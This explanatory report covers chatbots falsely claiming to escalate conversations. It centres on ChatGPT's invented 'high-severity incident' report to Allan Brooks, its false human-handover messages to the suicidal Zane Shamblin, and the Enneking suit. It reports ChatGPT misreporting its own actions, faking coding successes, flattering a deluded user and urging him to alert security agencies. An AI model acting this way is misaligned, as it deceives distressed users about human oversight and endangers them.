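# Chatbots' False Claims of Escalating Conversations to Staff, Authorities or Experts

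## What a chatbot can and cannot report

In late May 2025 ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, falsely told a Canadian corporate recruiter named Allan Brooks that it had marked their conversation for human review "as a high-severity incident". OpenAI later confirmed to Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, that ChatGPT had no means of sending a report to anyone, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

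A false escalation claim is a chatbot's statement that it has reported, flagged or handed over a conversation when it has not. Brooks was not the only person to misunderstand what ChatGPT could send. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) mentions a man who believed, before his death in April 2025, that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Earlier in May ChatGPT had also advised Brooks to contact people himself. He wrongly believed he had found a mathematical method for breaking the encryption that protects payments and private messages. ChatGPT told him to warn others and helped him write the emails. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which Brooks's lawyers filed against OpenAI in California, lists the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the US standards institute NIST among the bodies he contacted.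 This is an example of urged outside contact, which means a chatbot's advice that the user take a supposed discovery or danger to an agency, scientist, company or journalist. Referral to crisis help is different, because a chatbot that gives a suicidal user a hotline number is sending that user to people whose job is to help with a problem the user actually has.

False escalation claims and urging users to contact outsiders belong together because both bring an outsider into a conversation that has none. A user who is told that staff already know may simply wait, while one who is told that an agency must know will probably write to it and then have to make sense of its silence. ChatGPT told Brooks that people were not answering because his findings were so serious.

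### The model, its tools and the company

ChatGPT's replies reach the user as text in a chat window. A language model, the tools the developer has connected to it, and the company's systems for monitoring the service and answering customers all operate behind that window. A user cannot tell from the text which of these, if any, has done something.

A language model writes a chatbot's replies by adding one likely word after another to the text it is given. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript for the New York Times, has called chatbots "improv machines" because they continue a conversation from patterns learned in training and from what the conversation already contains. Her comments appear in *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of the newspaper's August 2025 article. The model produces a sentence such as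 "I have escalated this" in the same way as any other, and can do so without checking whether anything was escalated. A fluent, specific and false statement produced without any check against fact is called a confabulation. The term does not imply intent, unlike "lied", the word Brooks's lawyers use.

Tools are software that the model can run, such as a web search or a program that executes code. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request in a fixed format. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. The system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, usually lists the available tools. If the developer has provided no tool for writing to the safety team, a chatbot that claims to have written to the team has not sent a message.

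Brooks had little chance of telling ChatGPT's actual work from its false claims. It wrote real computer programs for him at first, but when these made little progress, it reported successes that had not happened. It also falsely claimed that it could keep working while he slept.

The company's monitoring and user support run outside the conversation, and the chatbot does not operate them. Monitoring includes classifiers, which are separate programs that score messages for risk and can alert staff or change the chatbot's reply. It also includes human review, in which the developer's staff or contractors read conversations. Support staff answer users' emails. Wilkins, in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, summarising Adler, writes that ChatGPT has no access to the system that flags conversations. According to another article in Futurism, it also cannot find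 out whether an automatic flag has been raised.

When Brooks pressed ChatGPT, it claimed that his language of distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had also raised a manual one. ChatGPT could not raise a manual flag. An automatic flag could conceivably have existed, since OpenAI did run classifiers, but ChatGPT had no way to know. The claims were plausible because chatbots do have tools and OpenAI does have reviewers. Even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wondered after reading the messages whether the company had given ChatGPT the ability to raise flags since he left.

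### The path of one message

When a user asks ChatGPT to report a conversation to OpenAI, the software combines the request with the system prompt, any stored memories of earlier chats and the conversation so far, and gives this text to the model. The model writes a reply. If it has a suitable tool, it can also call that tool to send a report. Otherwise, the request produces no report, even if the model writes that it sent one.

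Classifiers may score the same message, and their scores do not depend on what the chatbot claims to have done. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) describes classifiers that automatically blocked replies that went against the model's safety training. A small team reviewed conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm other people, and could ban the account and refer an imminent threat of serious violence to the police. OpenAI did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing users' privacy.

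OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer review process. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then read the flagged part in context. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. This describes the process in April 2026 and does not establish what review process applied to conversations a year earlier.

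The user can also raise a concern themselves. Clicking the thumbs-down button under a reply records disapproval of that reply, and an email to support may reach an employee. A person at OpenAI could therefore read the message because software had flagged it for review or because the user had contacted the company. Neither would happen because ChatGPT said it was reporting the conversation.

### OpenAI's channels in spring and summer 2025

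The public evidence that ChatGPT could not file a report comes mostly through Adler. The complaint cites him for the point and the Futurism articles draw on his analysis, so neither is separate confirmation. OpenAI's post of August 2025 supports him indirectly. It says the company was still considering a feature that would let ChatGPT, in severe cases and with the user's prior consent, reach out to a contact the user had chosen. Messaging such a contact is different from reporting to OpenAI's staff, but a company still considering that feature in August is unlikely to have given ChatGPT any way to file reports in May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced a related feature in May 2026, in which the company's automated systems and trained reviewers detect the risk.

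Feedback buttons and a support address did exist. The known use of the buttons was to help train the model, which is very different from a member of staff opening a case. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training signals. Brooks tried to reach a person through support after ChatGPT had failed him. He wrote to "formally report a deeply troubling experience" and offered full transcripts. Adler recounts that, after some back-and-forth with an automated screener, the company explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. Brooks asked for escalation to the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next message discussed chatbots' mistakes in general terms and encouraged him to use the thumbs-down button.

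He eventually got a reply that seemed to come from a person. It conceded "a critical failure in the safeguards", a phrase that both the New York Times and the complaint quote. According to Adler, as Nolan reports, support's responses were still largely generic or misdirected, and support did not escalate the case to Trust & Safety. So the channel existed, but in the case we know best it did not lead to the escalation that ChatGPT had said was already under way.

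Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe OpenAI's monitoring in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In the spring of 2025, they report, the company's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. One of the first signs of trouble came from users, who in March sent chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders a series of strange emails about revelatory conversations with ChatGPT.

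The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems tracked his conversations as they happened and flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. According to the lawsuit, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, the systems scored 181 of the messages above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. These figures do not necessarily contradict the newspaper, because a classifier can score a message, and even block a reply, without anyone at the company looking for the person who wrote it. The August post mentions human review only for planned harm to others. If both accounts are right, OpenAI had software that detected self-harm content but no routine for involving a person when it did.

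OpenAI's safeguards covered delusion even less. The same post says that the company's first measures concentrated on acute self-harm. It concedes that if a user had not slept for two nights and believed he was invincible, ChatGPT might miss the danger or subtly reinforce the belief. Adler later ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers over one of Brooks's conversations, which contained more than 200 replies from ChatGPT, and they flagged 83% of those replies as over-validating. His test shows that the means of detection existed, but not that OpenAI was running those classifiers on live conversations in May. He told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

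Nothing interrupted Brooks's conversation either. A study published in March 2025 had given safety researchers at OpenAI the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea was dropped until months later. Altman said in the summer that the company tries to cut off conversations that go down a rabbit hole, or to suggest another way of thinking. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat, saw no sign of that. The company has since begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

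### Delusional spirals and sycophancy

Even a search for suicide or violence might have missed Brooks's conversation, which was about mathematics, inventions and national security. It was a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce a false belief turn by turn. Brooks spent some 300 hours on it in 21 days and asked more than 50 times whether what they were discussing was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. The length matters because the model generates each reply as a continuation of the earlier turns. When Brooks described his discoveries to Google's chatbot Gemini in a fresh chat, Gemini put the chance that they were true near zero. The New York Times then gave Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot Claude excerpts from the middle of the conversation, and both carried on much as ChatGPT had. The test was rough, since it used fewer than 20 messages of context each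 time. "Spiral" describes a conversation and is not a diagnosis. Vasan saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features in the chat, while Brooks's therapist did not think him psychotic or clinically delusional. Michigan Public (2026) reports that people also apply the word to unhealthy emotional attachments.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or comply with the user at the expense of accuracy. It comes partly from training, in which people rate replies and tend to prefer the ones that praise them. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had learned too much from replies users liked. The company had not tested it specifically for sycophancy, although the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had said the new version felt off. Users complained at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It restored a version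 from late March, but Altman, its chief executive, had by then described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, which included the March one. Brooks asked his first question about pi on 6 May, so he was probably talking to a model that Altman had already called too sycophantic.

### How the evidence became public

Usually only the user and the company can see a ChatGPT conversation, so nearly everything known about false escalation claims comes from conversations that someone chose to share. Brooks posted a comment on Reddit, and the New York Times contacted him. He gave its reporters an export of his entire history, and they analysed a part of it that was more than 3,000 pages long. They read hundreds of those pages and used AI systems to query and summarise the rest. Adler then studied the chats in full and published ChatGPT's false claims of escalation. No other case has been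 as open to outside checking.

Court filings also quote chat logs, but lawyers choose the passages, and the statements around them are allegations. Filings can also come late. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) reports that Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, needed six months before he was ready to review his logs.

Press reports cover more people in less detail. By November 2025 the New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalised and three died. A study led from King's College London, summarised in Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), took its 17 cases from news articles, so it cannot serve as a check on them. Researchers have begun to collect logs directly. Haber and Ong (2026), with several co-authors, analysed the conversations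 of 19 users who say that chatbots harmed them psychologically. Many of the 19 came from a support group, so the sample helps show how spirals unfold but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

Controlled experiments can test whether a chatbot makes such claims, but they don't involve a distressed person. OpenAI's own documents are the only public source for much of what happens after a classifier raises a flag. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. In August 2025, after Raine's parents had filed their suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

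## The full transcript of Allan Brooks's conversation

Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT began on 6 May 2025 with a question about pi. Over the next three weeks he spent some 300 hours on it and wrote about 90,000 words, while ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Within days they were discussing a supposed new mathematics in which numbers change over time. ChatGPT named it "chronoarithmics" and claimed that it could break the encryption that protects the internet. Midway through the three weeks, while Brooks believed these claims, ChatGPT urged him to contact outsiders. It falsely claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI at the end, after he had stopped believing them.

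### Warnings to agencies and experts

On 13 May Brooks asked ChatGPT whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop. It denied this and told him that he had "cracked 1024-bit keys" and that his code would work just as well outside the chat. The amended complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, reproduces the reply in full. The New York Times later asked Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, whether the ideas had merit. Neither the formulas nor the programs persuaded him, and he said they mixed the precise technical meanings of terms with looser ones.

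If the code could break encryption, Brooks had a disaster to prevent. According to *Man vs. Machine*, Milton's (2026) profile of Brooks for Toronto Life magazine, ChatGPT wrote of digital security, "You just showed it can be broken," and directed him to alert Public Safety Canada, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the US National Security Agency.

On 15 May, nine days after the question about pi, Brooks wrote to the agencies and attached disclosure documents that ChatGPT had prepared. He also messaged cryptography experts across North America on LinkedIn. In one message, he claimed that a system called ChronoCrack had "successfully breached standardized post-quantum cryptographic algorithms", which are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. He phoned the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person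 who answered write his message down.

ChatGPT had also suggested that Brooks add a title to his LinkedIn profile so that people would take him seriously. The title was "independent security researcher" according to the lawyers and the New York Times, and "independent cryptography researcher" according to Milton. Brooks was a recruiter who had not finished high school. Writing persuasive messages to strangers was part of his job, but he could not check the results he was reporting. The recipients, who could have checked them, got an alarming claim from someone with an invented credential and no track record.

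The one person who answered was, according to the New York Times, a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. Milton writes that the only reply came two days after the first messages, from a cryptography expert who sent Brooks puzzles to crack with his method and then stopped responding. The two accounts probably concern the same person. Puzzles are a good test of a claim to break codes, and this was the closest Brooks came to an expert check, but the exchange ended without a verdict.

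### How Brooks and ChatGPT explained the silence

Nobody else had written back to Brooks, and ChatGPT told him this was because the findings were so serious. On 17 May it wrote that "real-time passive surveillance by at least one national security agency is now probable". Brooks texted a friend who had been following the discoveries, "Forget everything I told you." He told Milton that he began looking through his curtains before going outside, expected a black van to come for him, and scanned the line of parents at his son's school for agents.

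In the first week, ChatGPT had written about patents and licensing fees, and Brooks had joked to the same friend about his first million dollars. After 15 May he was afraid. His delusion was already well established before the outside contact, but the contact gave him something to fear, because he had told security agencies that he could defeat their codes and they had not answered. He was also sleeping and eating badly and smoking more cannabis, which Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who read parts of the chat, considered significant and Brooks did not. Still, the idea that an agency was watching him can be traced, because ChatGPT wrote it down and dated messages show when.

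ChatGPT also encouraged him to keep going. It told him he was "well within your rights — and moral obligation — to escalate", according to Tech Justice Law Project. When he considered pressing the National Security Agency harder, it called his instinct "dead on". That remark comes from the conversation of more than 200 ChatGPT messages on which Adler ran OpenAI's classifiers. Besides the over-validation described earlier, the classifiers flagged about 86% of the messages for unwavering agreement and about 91% for affirming that the user was unique. Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations, so these are not averages for the three weeks. The classifiers measured tone, and none of the categories he reported covered false statements about what ChatGPT had done. He found those by reading.

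By 19 May ChatGPT was using the warnings as evidence for the delusion. When Brooks said that his brother thought he was manic, with delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT listed reasons why he was not. Two of them were that he had asked for peer review and expert opinion and that he was trying to "warn and protect" people, both of which ChatGPT had told him to do. His brother, who had visited him and told him to snap out of it, was the only person known to have challenged the belief to his face. ChatGPT offered to help Brooks write a simplified version of the story for his brother.

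At about this time Brooks also asked for human help. He had put his theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which replied that if it were sound he would be a modern Einstein. He took this badly. "I need human help, Lawrence," he wrote to ChatGPT, using his name for it. "It's all too much." He said that he had lost his mind. By Milton's account, ChatGPT complimented him until he had goosebumps. It did not claim to have alerted anyone. Involving a person was much more urgent then than a week later, when he demanded a report, and ChatGPT should have referred him to a doctor or a crisis line. The New York Times found that ChatGPT recognised his distress only after the illusion had broken.

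The second round of outside contact began when ChatGPT suggested applying the theory to radio signals from space, claimed to have decoded a message, and sent Brooks to experts on extraterrestrial life. He wrote to Jill Tarter, a former director of the SETI Institute, which searches for such life, and to dozens of junior researchers. None of them replied. Brooks reasoned that a famous astronomer might ignore a stranger, but he found it harder to believe that every junior researcher would ignore a message from aliens. ChatGPT's earlier explanation, that people were not answering because the findings were so serious, no longer seems to have satisfied him. Milton dates this round to the eighteenth day after the question about pi, which would be 24 May, the day the delusion ended. If that is right, Brooks had been waiting only hours when the silence began to trouble him.

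That day he went back to Gemini, described the theory more neutrally as a hypothetical, and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the odds of such a discovery near zero. For half an hour he copied each chatbot's replies into the other, until ChatGPT stopped defending the theory. Much of his anger was about the people he had contacted. He wrote that he had "almost harassed people", and that he had been carrying the fate of humanity while he waited for institutions to reply.

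Silence from outsiders deepened Brooks's delusion as long as he found ChatGPT's explanation for the silence plausible. Once he no longer did, the silence helped to end the delusion.

### The false report to OpenAI

ChatGPT's apologies that evening were long and detailed. It sent Brooks documents with titles such as "gaslighting log" and acknowledged that he had lost time, energy and credibility. A 10:58 p.m. message described him skipping meals, calling national security agencies and "hoping for a reply". Most of this was accurate, so someone who had just read it had some reason to think ChatGPT was now telling the truth.

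Brooks wanted OpenAI to know what had happened so that it could fix ChatGPT for other users. According to Adler's analysis, which the blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* reproduces at length, Brooks wrote that the matter "needs to be reported to open ai immediately". ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation "internally right now" for OpenAI to review, and assured him that the company would take it seriously.

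Brooks doubted this. "Prove to me you're self reporting," he wrote. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* gives ChatGPT's answer in the most detail. ChatGPT listed phrases such as "report yourself" and "escalate this", along with a statement of being manipulated and in distress. It claimed that saying such things "automatically triggers a critical internal system-level moderation flag", even if it did not mark the conversation itself. It said it had also triggered the flag manually.

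This was worthless as proof because Brooks had no way to see a flag. But it was well suited to reassure him, because he had just used words very like those on the list. If the claim were true, he had already raised the alarm and needed to do nothing more.

A few hours later, Brooks came back and asked for the "status of self report". ChatGPT told him that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". It claimed that the reports had gone to the Trust & Safety and Policy teams and that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident". It said the incident involved psychological harm, false technical validation, unsafe real-world instruction, systemic misrepresentation, and Brooks's distress and calls for accountability. It also said that OpenAI's safety and moderation teams "will review this session manually".

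The Tech Justice Law Project places the demand for proof directly before this last answer and the automatic flag in a different conversation. Adler's order is more convincing because the reply begins with a status update, which fits a question about status. In either order, ChatGPT had three chances to say that it could not send a report, and each time it gave more detail. It first promised to act, then described a mechanism, and finally described a completed report with recipients, a severity level and a next step. Its list of harms was a fair summary of what had happened to Brooks.

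Milton also quotes this assurance from the exchanges: "Someone real is reviewing this because the system saw your suffering". This is the most consequential of the claims because the chatbot was telling a distressed man that a person was reading his words at that moment. A user might dismiss the other claims, which concern flags and queues, as automated processes.

### What OpenAI told Adler

According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, an October 2025 TechCrunch article, Adler contacted Brooks after reading about the case and obtained the full transcript. It is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler published his analysis that month with Brooks's permission.

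He told Nolan that ChatGPT was so insistent that he doubted his own knowledge of OpenAI's systems. He therefore asked the company, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not report a conversation.

The published versions of that answer differ slightly. Nolan reported that OpenAI confirmed chatbots had not gained the ability to report themselves. According to the complaint, which cites Adler, OpenAI confirmed that users cannot manually trigger human review through ChatGPT. Both versions rule out ChatGPT's claim that it had manually filed a report at Brooks's request. Neither shows whether OpenAI's automatic systems flagged the conversation independently.

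OpenAI's public comment was less direct. A spokesperson told Nolan that the interactions were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, for instance by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks. The statement did not mention the invented reports, so the confirmation rests on Adler's account of what the company told him. Adler is a critic of OpenAI, but he published its answer under his own name, the company did not dispute it when asked about his findings, and the answer agrees with what he already knew from working there.

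### What OpenAI's support team told Brooks

Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support address. He said ChatGPT had insisted that the fate of the world was in his hands, encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report nonexistent security vulnerabilities to the National Security Agency and other bodies. He wrote that others "may not be as lucky" as he was in stepping away before harm occurred.

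When support answered with advice on personalisation settings, Brooks asked whether anyone had read his email. "This is not about personality changes," he wrote, calling his email a serious report of psychological harm. Support then explained why the company encourages users to "approach ChatGPT critically", although Brooks had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a reality check.

The later reply, which seemed to come from a person, acknowledged the psychological impact, the reinforcement of false narratives and the possible real-world consequences. Milton notes that it was signed without a surname. Like ChatGPT's invented incident report, it described the harm accurately and told Brooks that OpenAI understood how serious it was. This time, though, somebody at the company, or at least its support system, had actually received his message.

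Support still did not pass the case on after receiving it. Landymore reports that Adler told TechCrunch he was "really concerned by how OpenAI handled support here". Adler told Nolan that people accept that chatbots make mistakes but hope that humans are watching for the worst cases, and that the human safety nets seemed not to have worked here.

### What the false reports did to Brooks

ChatGPT claimed to have reported itself only after Brooks had recognized his delusion, so the claims cannot have caused the delusion, his paranoia in mid-May, his neglect of work or his emails to agencies. The claims could only have harmed his later attempt to report, his trust in ChatGPT and his recovery.

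The clearest effect of ChatGPT's assurances is that, for at least a few hours, they took the place of a real report to OpenAI, which nobody had sent. It is unclear whether they delayed Brooks's email to support any longer than that. Adler writes that Brooks contacted support after realising that ChatGPT was not going to come through for him, which suggests that he waited and then gave up. Milton describes him as hedging his bets, which suggests that he still thought the report might be real and wrote anyway. Neither gives the date of the first email. The delay was probably short, and given how support handled the email, sending it earlier would probably not have helped.

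A more trusting user might have stopped after reading "someone real is reviewing this". Brooks had just learned that ChatGPT's assurances were unreliable, and he had asked it for proof. The false report did not stop him, but he was at his most suspicious then, so his case is weak evidence of how it would affect someone who still believed the chatbot. Adler's reaction is better evidence. He had no delusion and knew the company's systems from the inside, yet he still felt he had to ask about it.

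Brooks had already called ChatGPT dangerous, so the false reports probably did little further damage to his trust in it. But he still asked it to pass on his complaint, which suggests that he saw it as a channel to OpenAI even when he no longer believed what it told him about mathematics. ChatGPT's false claims abused that remaining trust. They also put him back in a familiar position. In mid-May, ChatGPT had told him that an unseen agency was probably watching him. Now it told him that unseen staff were reading his words, and he again had to wait for a reply. None of the accounts records Brooks saying that this set him back, so that is an inference from the order of the messages.

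There is even less evidence about recovery. When Brooks wrote that the experience had made his mental health "2000x worse", ChatGPT suggested a mental health professional and gave him the number of a suicide hotline, a real referral that he could act on himself. In July he began seeing a therapist. Étienne Brisson, whose relative had come to believe he was in love with a chatbot, contacted him after a Reddit post, and they started an online support group for people with similar experiences. The group's moderators are clear that it does not replace therapy, Michigan Public reports. At the end of 2025 Brooks resigned from his recruiting job to work for the group's parent organisation, the Human Line, and by January 2026 he was overseeing more than 200 members.

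OpenAI's real reply seems to have influenced what Brooks did next more than ChatGPT's false ones did. Milton writes that Brooks decided to sue after reading the support agent's email. His lawsuit demands, among other changes, that ChatGPT automatically report suicidal thoughts or delusional beliefs to a user's emergency contacts. This is in effect what ChatGPT had falsely claimed to do, except that the reports would go to relatives or friends instead of OpenAI's staff. The company had not filed a defence when Milton's article appeared in March 2026. It called his experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation".

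### What one transcript can and cannot show

Most accounts of chatbot delusions depend on screenshots, but a complete export contains both sides of the conversation, including the user's doubts and the prompts that came before a striking reply. Messages in Brooks's export are timed to the second. They show that ChatGPT urged him to contact outsiders before the fear of surveillance began, and claimed to report itself only after the delusion ended. They also show that Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was role-playing, and that he had not asked it to.

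Brooks released the transcript himself and is now seeking damages, so he has an interest in how people read it. This casts less doubt on the wording than on how it is interpreted. He gave the New York Times his conversation history months before he sued, and the newspaper sent parts of it to OpenAI. OpenAI treated the interactions as genuine when it told Nolan that they were with an earlier version, and it presumably had records to check them against. The public has not seen the full text, only the passages that reporters, Adler and Brooks's lawyers chose. These accounts sometimes differ on the order of the messages, as with the demand for proof, and on the length of the episode, which is 21 days in the newspaper and the complaint and 19 in a caption to Milton's article.

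The transcript records only what happened in the chat window. The accounts of the black van, the curtains and the agents at the school come from Brooks's memory or from what he told ChatGPT at the time. The recipients of his warnings have not explained why they did not reply, so it is unknown whether they took the emails for spam, recognised a person in distress or never opened them.

A single case cannot show how often ChatGPT made such claims. Brooks asked it to report itself, and he pressed when he doubted the answer. A user who never asked might not have received a false claim of a report, and another who asked on a different day might have received an honest refusal. Brooks was also unusually well placed to complain, because he had kept his job, had come out of the delusion, and was willing to let strangers read what he calls "a diary of my unravelling". Someone who accepted the first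 assurance would have had no reason to publish it. Only OpenAI's records could show whether an automatic flag ever existed for his conversation, and whether anyone at the company opened it before he wrote in.

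## Court filings on users who died or came close to it

Two months after ChatGPT falsely told Allan Brooks that OpenAI's staff would read his conversation, it told Zane Shamblin, who was suicidal, that a person was taking over the chat. Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University, received this message in early July 2025 and again minutes before he died by suicide on 25 July. Nobody took over either time.

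Shamblin's parents, Kirk and Alicia, are suing OpenAI. Their amended complaint, written by the Tech Justice Law Project and two other law firms, includes a transcript of his last conversation that gives the time of every message to the second. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera's CNN article, *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, draws on nearly 70 pages of chats from that night and on excerpts from thousands of pages of earlier ones. The wording of the messages is therefore well documented, but Shamblin, unlike Brooks, cannot explain what he took them to mean.

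### The first handover message

Shamblin began using ChatGPT in October 2023 for help with his computer science course. That November, he asked it how it was going, and it replied that it was just a computer program and had no feelings. By the end of 2024 it was answering him in slang, like a friend, and he had nicknamed it "byte". In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m. every day.

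On 2 June Shamblin told ChatGPT that he had thought about suicide every day for about two months. The conversation lasted almost four hours, and according to his parents' lawyers ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline only twice. Two days later he stopped answering his parents' calls. On 17 June his father asked the police to check on him, and officers broke down the door of his apartment. Shamblin phoned his parents while the officers were there, and this was the last time they heard his voice.

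Around 4 July he told ChatGPT that he was ignoring messages from his siblings and grandmother and no longer wanted to exist. ChatGPT offered to help him write a short note to his family, but it also called his isolation "a lifeboat". Then it wrote, "i'm letting a human take over from here". It described this human as someone trained to support him through such moments and told him to "hang tight".

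Shamblin answered "mic check" and asked, "can you do that?" ChatGPT replied that it could not do that itself and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". According to the complaint, ChatGPT then encouraged him to keep talking to it.

Lawyers for Shamblin's parents write that ChatGPT told him the handover was a lie and that no such function existed. But in the words they quote, ChatGPT denied that it could bring in a person and left open whether the automatic message had alerted anyone. The lawyers also write that Shamblin asked for a human to take over, although the only words of his that they quote are "mic check" and the question. He may have wanted a person, or he may have been curious about how ChatGPT worked. Either way, he was suicidal, had been avoiding his family for a month, and was asking about human help, so ChatGPT should have told him plainly that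 nobody was coming and given him a number to call.

### The last night

Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT began at about 11:35 p.m. on 24 July. He was alone, and he told ChatGPT that he meant to end his life that night. For more than four hours, ChatGPT mostly answered with affirmation. Kuznia and colleagues found that it occasionally suggested he could change his mind and once wrote that he would not be weak for staying. During those hours, it did not give him a hotline number or offer him a human to talk to.

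At 3:54 a.m. he sent the first of eight farewell messages, most of them nearly identical. ChatGPT answered the first two with praise and declarations of love. The third, sent at 4:08, made clear that he might die within moments. Two seconds later ChatGPT replied with almost the same text as in early July.

He sent the farewell again 20 seconds after that reply. ChatGPT repeated the handover message and added the number of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people in the United States can call or text. It had not given a hotline number earlier that night. He sent three more farewells, and ChatGPT answered each with a handover message that left out the number. At 4:11 he wrote once more, and ChatGPT went back to praising him in a long message that told him he had done well. He did not reply. A police officer found him dead about seven hours later.

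ChatGPT's last reply came less than three minutes after the first handover message. The transcript shows no third participant, and each answer arrived within two seconds, too quickly for a person to have read the user's message and typed a reply. His parents' lawyers state that ChatGPT notified nobody.

### Fixed safety text or the model's own words

The complaint describes the handover message inconsistently. It calls the July message a "complete fiction", implying that OpenAI had built no such feature, but calls the messages of the last night a "broken pop-up message", implying that OpenAI had built one that failed. CNN reported that ChatGPT's "safety feature" took effect at 4:08 and, citing the lawsuit, that ChatGPT does not appear to offer a human takeover.

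Some of the evidence suggests that the handover message was a fixed text. The same sentences appeared three weeks apart, and then five times in under two minutes. A model usually varies its wording more than this when it composes new replies, and ChatGPT's messages of praise that night did vary. The handover message also interrupted the slang and jokes, and it first came in reply to the most explicit farewell up to that point.

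Small differences between the copies suggest that a model wrote the message anew each time. The greeting "hey zane" ends with a full stop in some copies, a comma in one and a dash in others. The copies also mix straight and curly apostrophes, and one is in bold and continues with a paragraph about the hotline. All of them are in lower case, the style ChatGPT used with Shamblin. Software that inserts a stored message would normally produce the same characters every time. A company that had written a standard reply for suicidal users would also probably have put the hotline number in every copy. ChatGPT's instructions in the OpenAI guidelines that CNN quotes were to make users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but the quoted lines do not mention handing the conversation to a person.

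The most likely explanation lies between the two. The model may have learned the text closely during training, or received it in hidden instructions, and then reproduced it in the style of the conversation. Something also seems to have triggered it for some messages and not others. Shamblin's second and last farewells were almost identical, and both drew praise. The five in between each ended with some extra words and drew the handover text. A classifier that scored each message separately could produce this pattern, but so could a model sensitive to small changes in wording.

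ChatGPT's explanation that the message popped up automatically is weak evidence, because it had told Brooks about automatic flags just as confidently, though it could not see them. Only OpenAI's records could show what produced the text.

Whether the model or OpenAI employees wrote the message affects who is responsible for the false statement. If the model wrote it, it was a confabulation like the report ChatGPT invented for Brooks, but if employees did, people at OpenAI approved a promise that the service could not keep. The distinction may matter less in court, because Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in another suit, cites a California statute that bars the developer of an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

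### OpenAI's response and the state of the suit

OpenAI told CNN that Shamblin's death was "an incredibly heartbreaking situation", the phrase it also used about Brooks, and that it was reviewing the filings. It said it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to better recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. OpenAI did not dispute the transcript or mention the handover message in its statement, and it does not appear to have explained that message in court or elsewhere.

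Shamblin's family sued on 6 November 2025 in Los Angeles County. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm writing for technology companies, treated the case as a test of new theories of product liability and advised developers to watch how courts respond. According to Tech Justice Law, formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, the Shamblins are the first plaintiffs to allege that OpenAI and Altman committed manslaughter. They want an injunction that would, among other things, require ChatGPT to notify a user's emergency contacts when the user expresses suicidal thoughts. The organisation describes the suit as part of a coordinated California proceeding, in which one court handles similar cases together. No court is known to have ruled on whether the handover message contributed to Shamblin's death.

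### What ChatGPT told Joshua Enneking

A second suit in the coordinated proceeding also concerns a false statement about reporting. Joshua Enneking died by suicide in August 2025, at age 26 according to California Insider's *Suicides and Delusions*. His mother, Karen Enneking, is suing OpenAI and Altman. Her lawyers summarise the case in Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*.

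According to the summary, ChatGPT had told Enneking that if he gave comprehensive details of an imminent suicide plan, the chat would be escalated so that the police could intervene. He spent hours giving such details on the day he died, but nobody came. His lawyers describe these messages as a clear cry for help.

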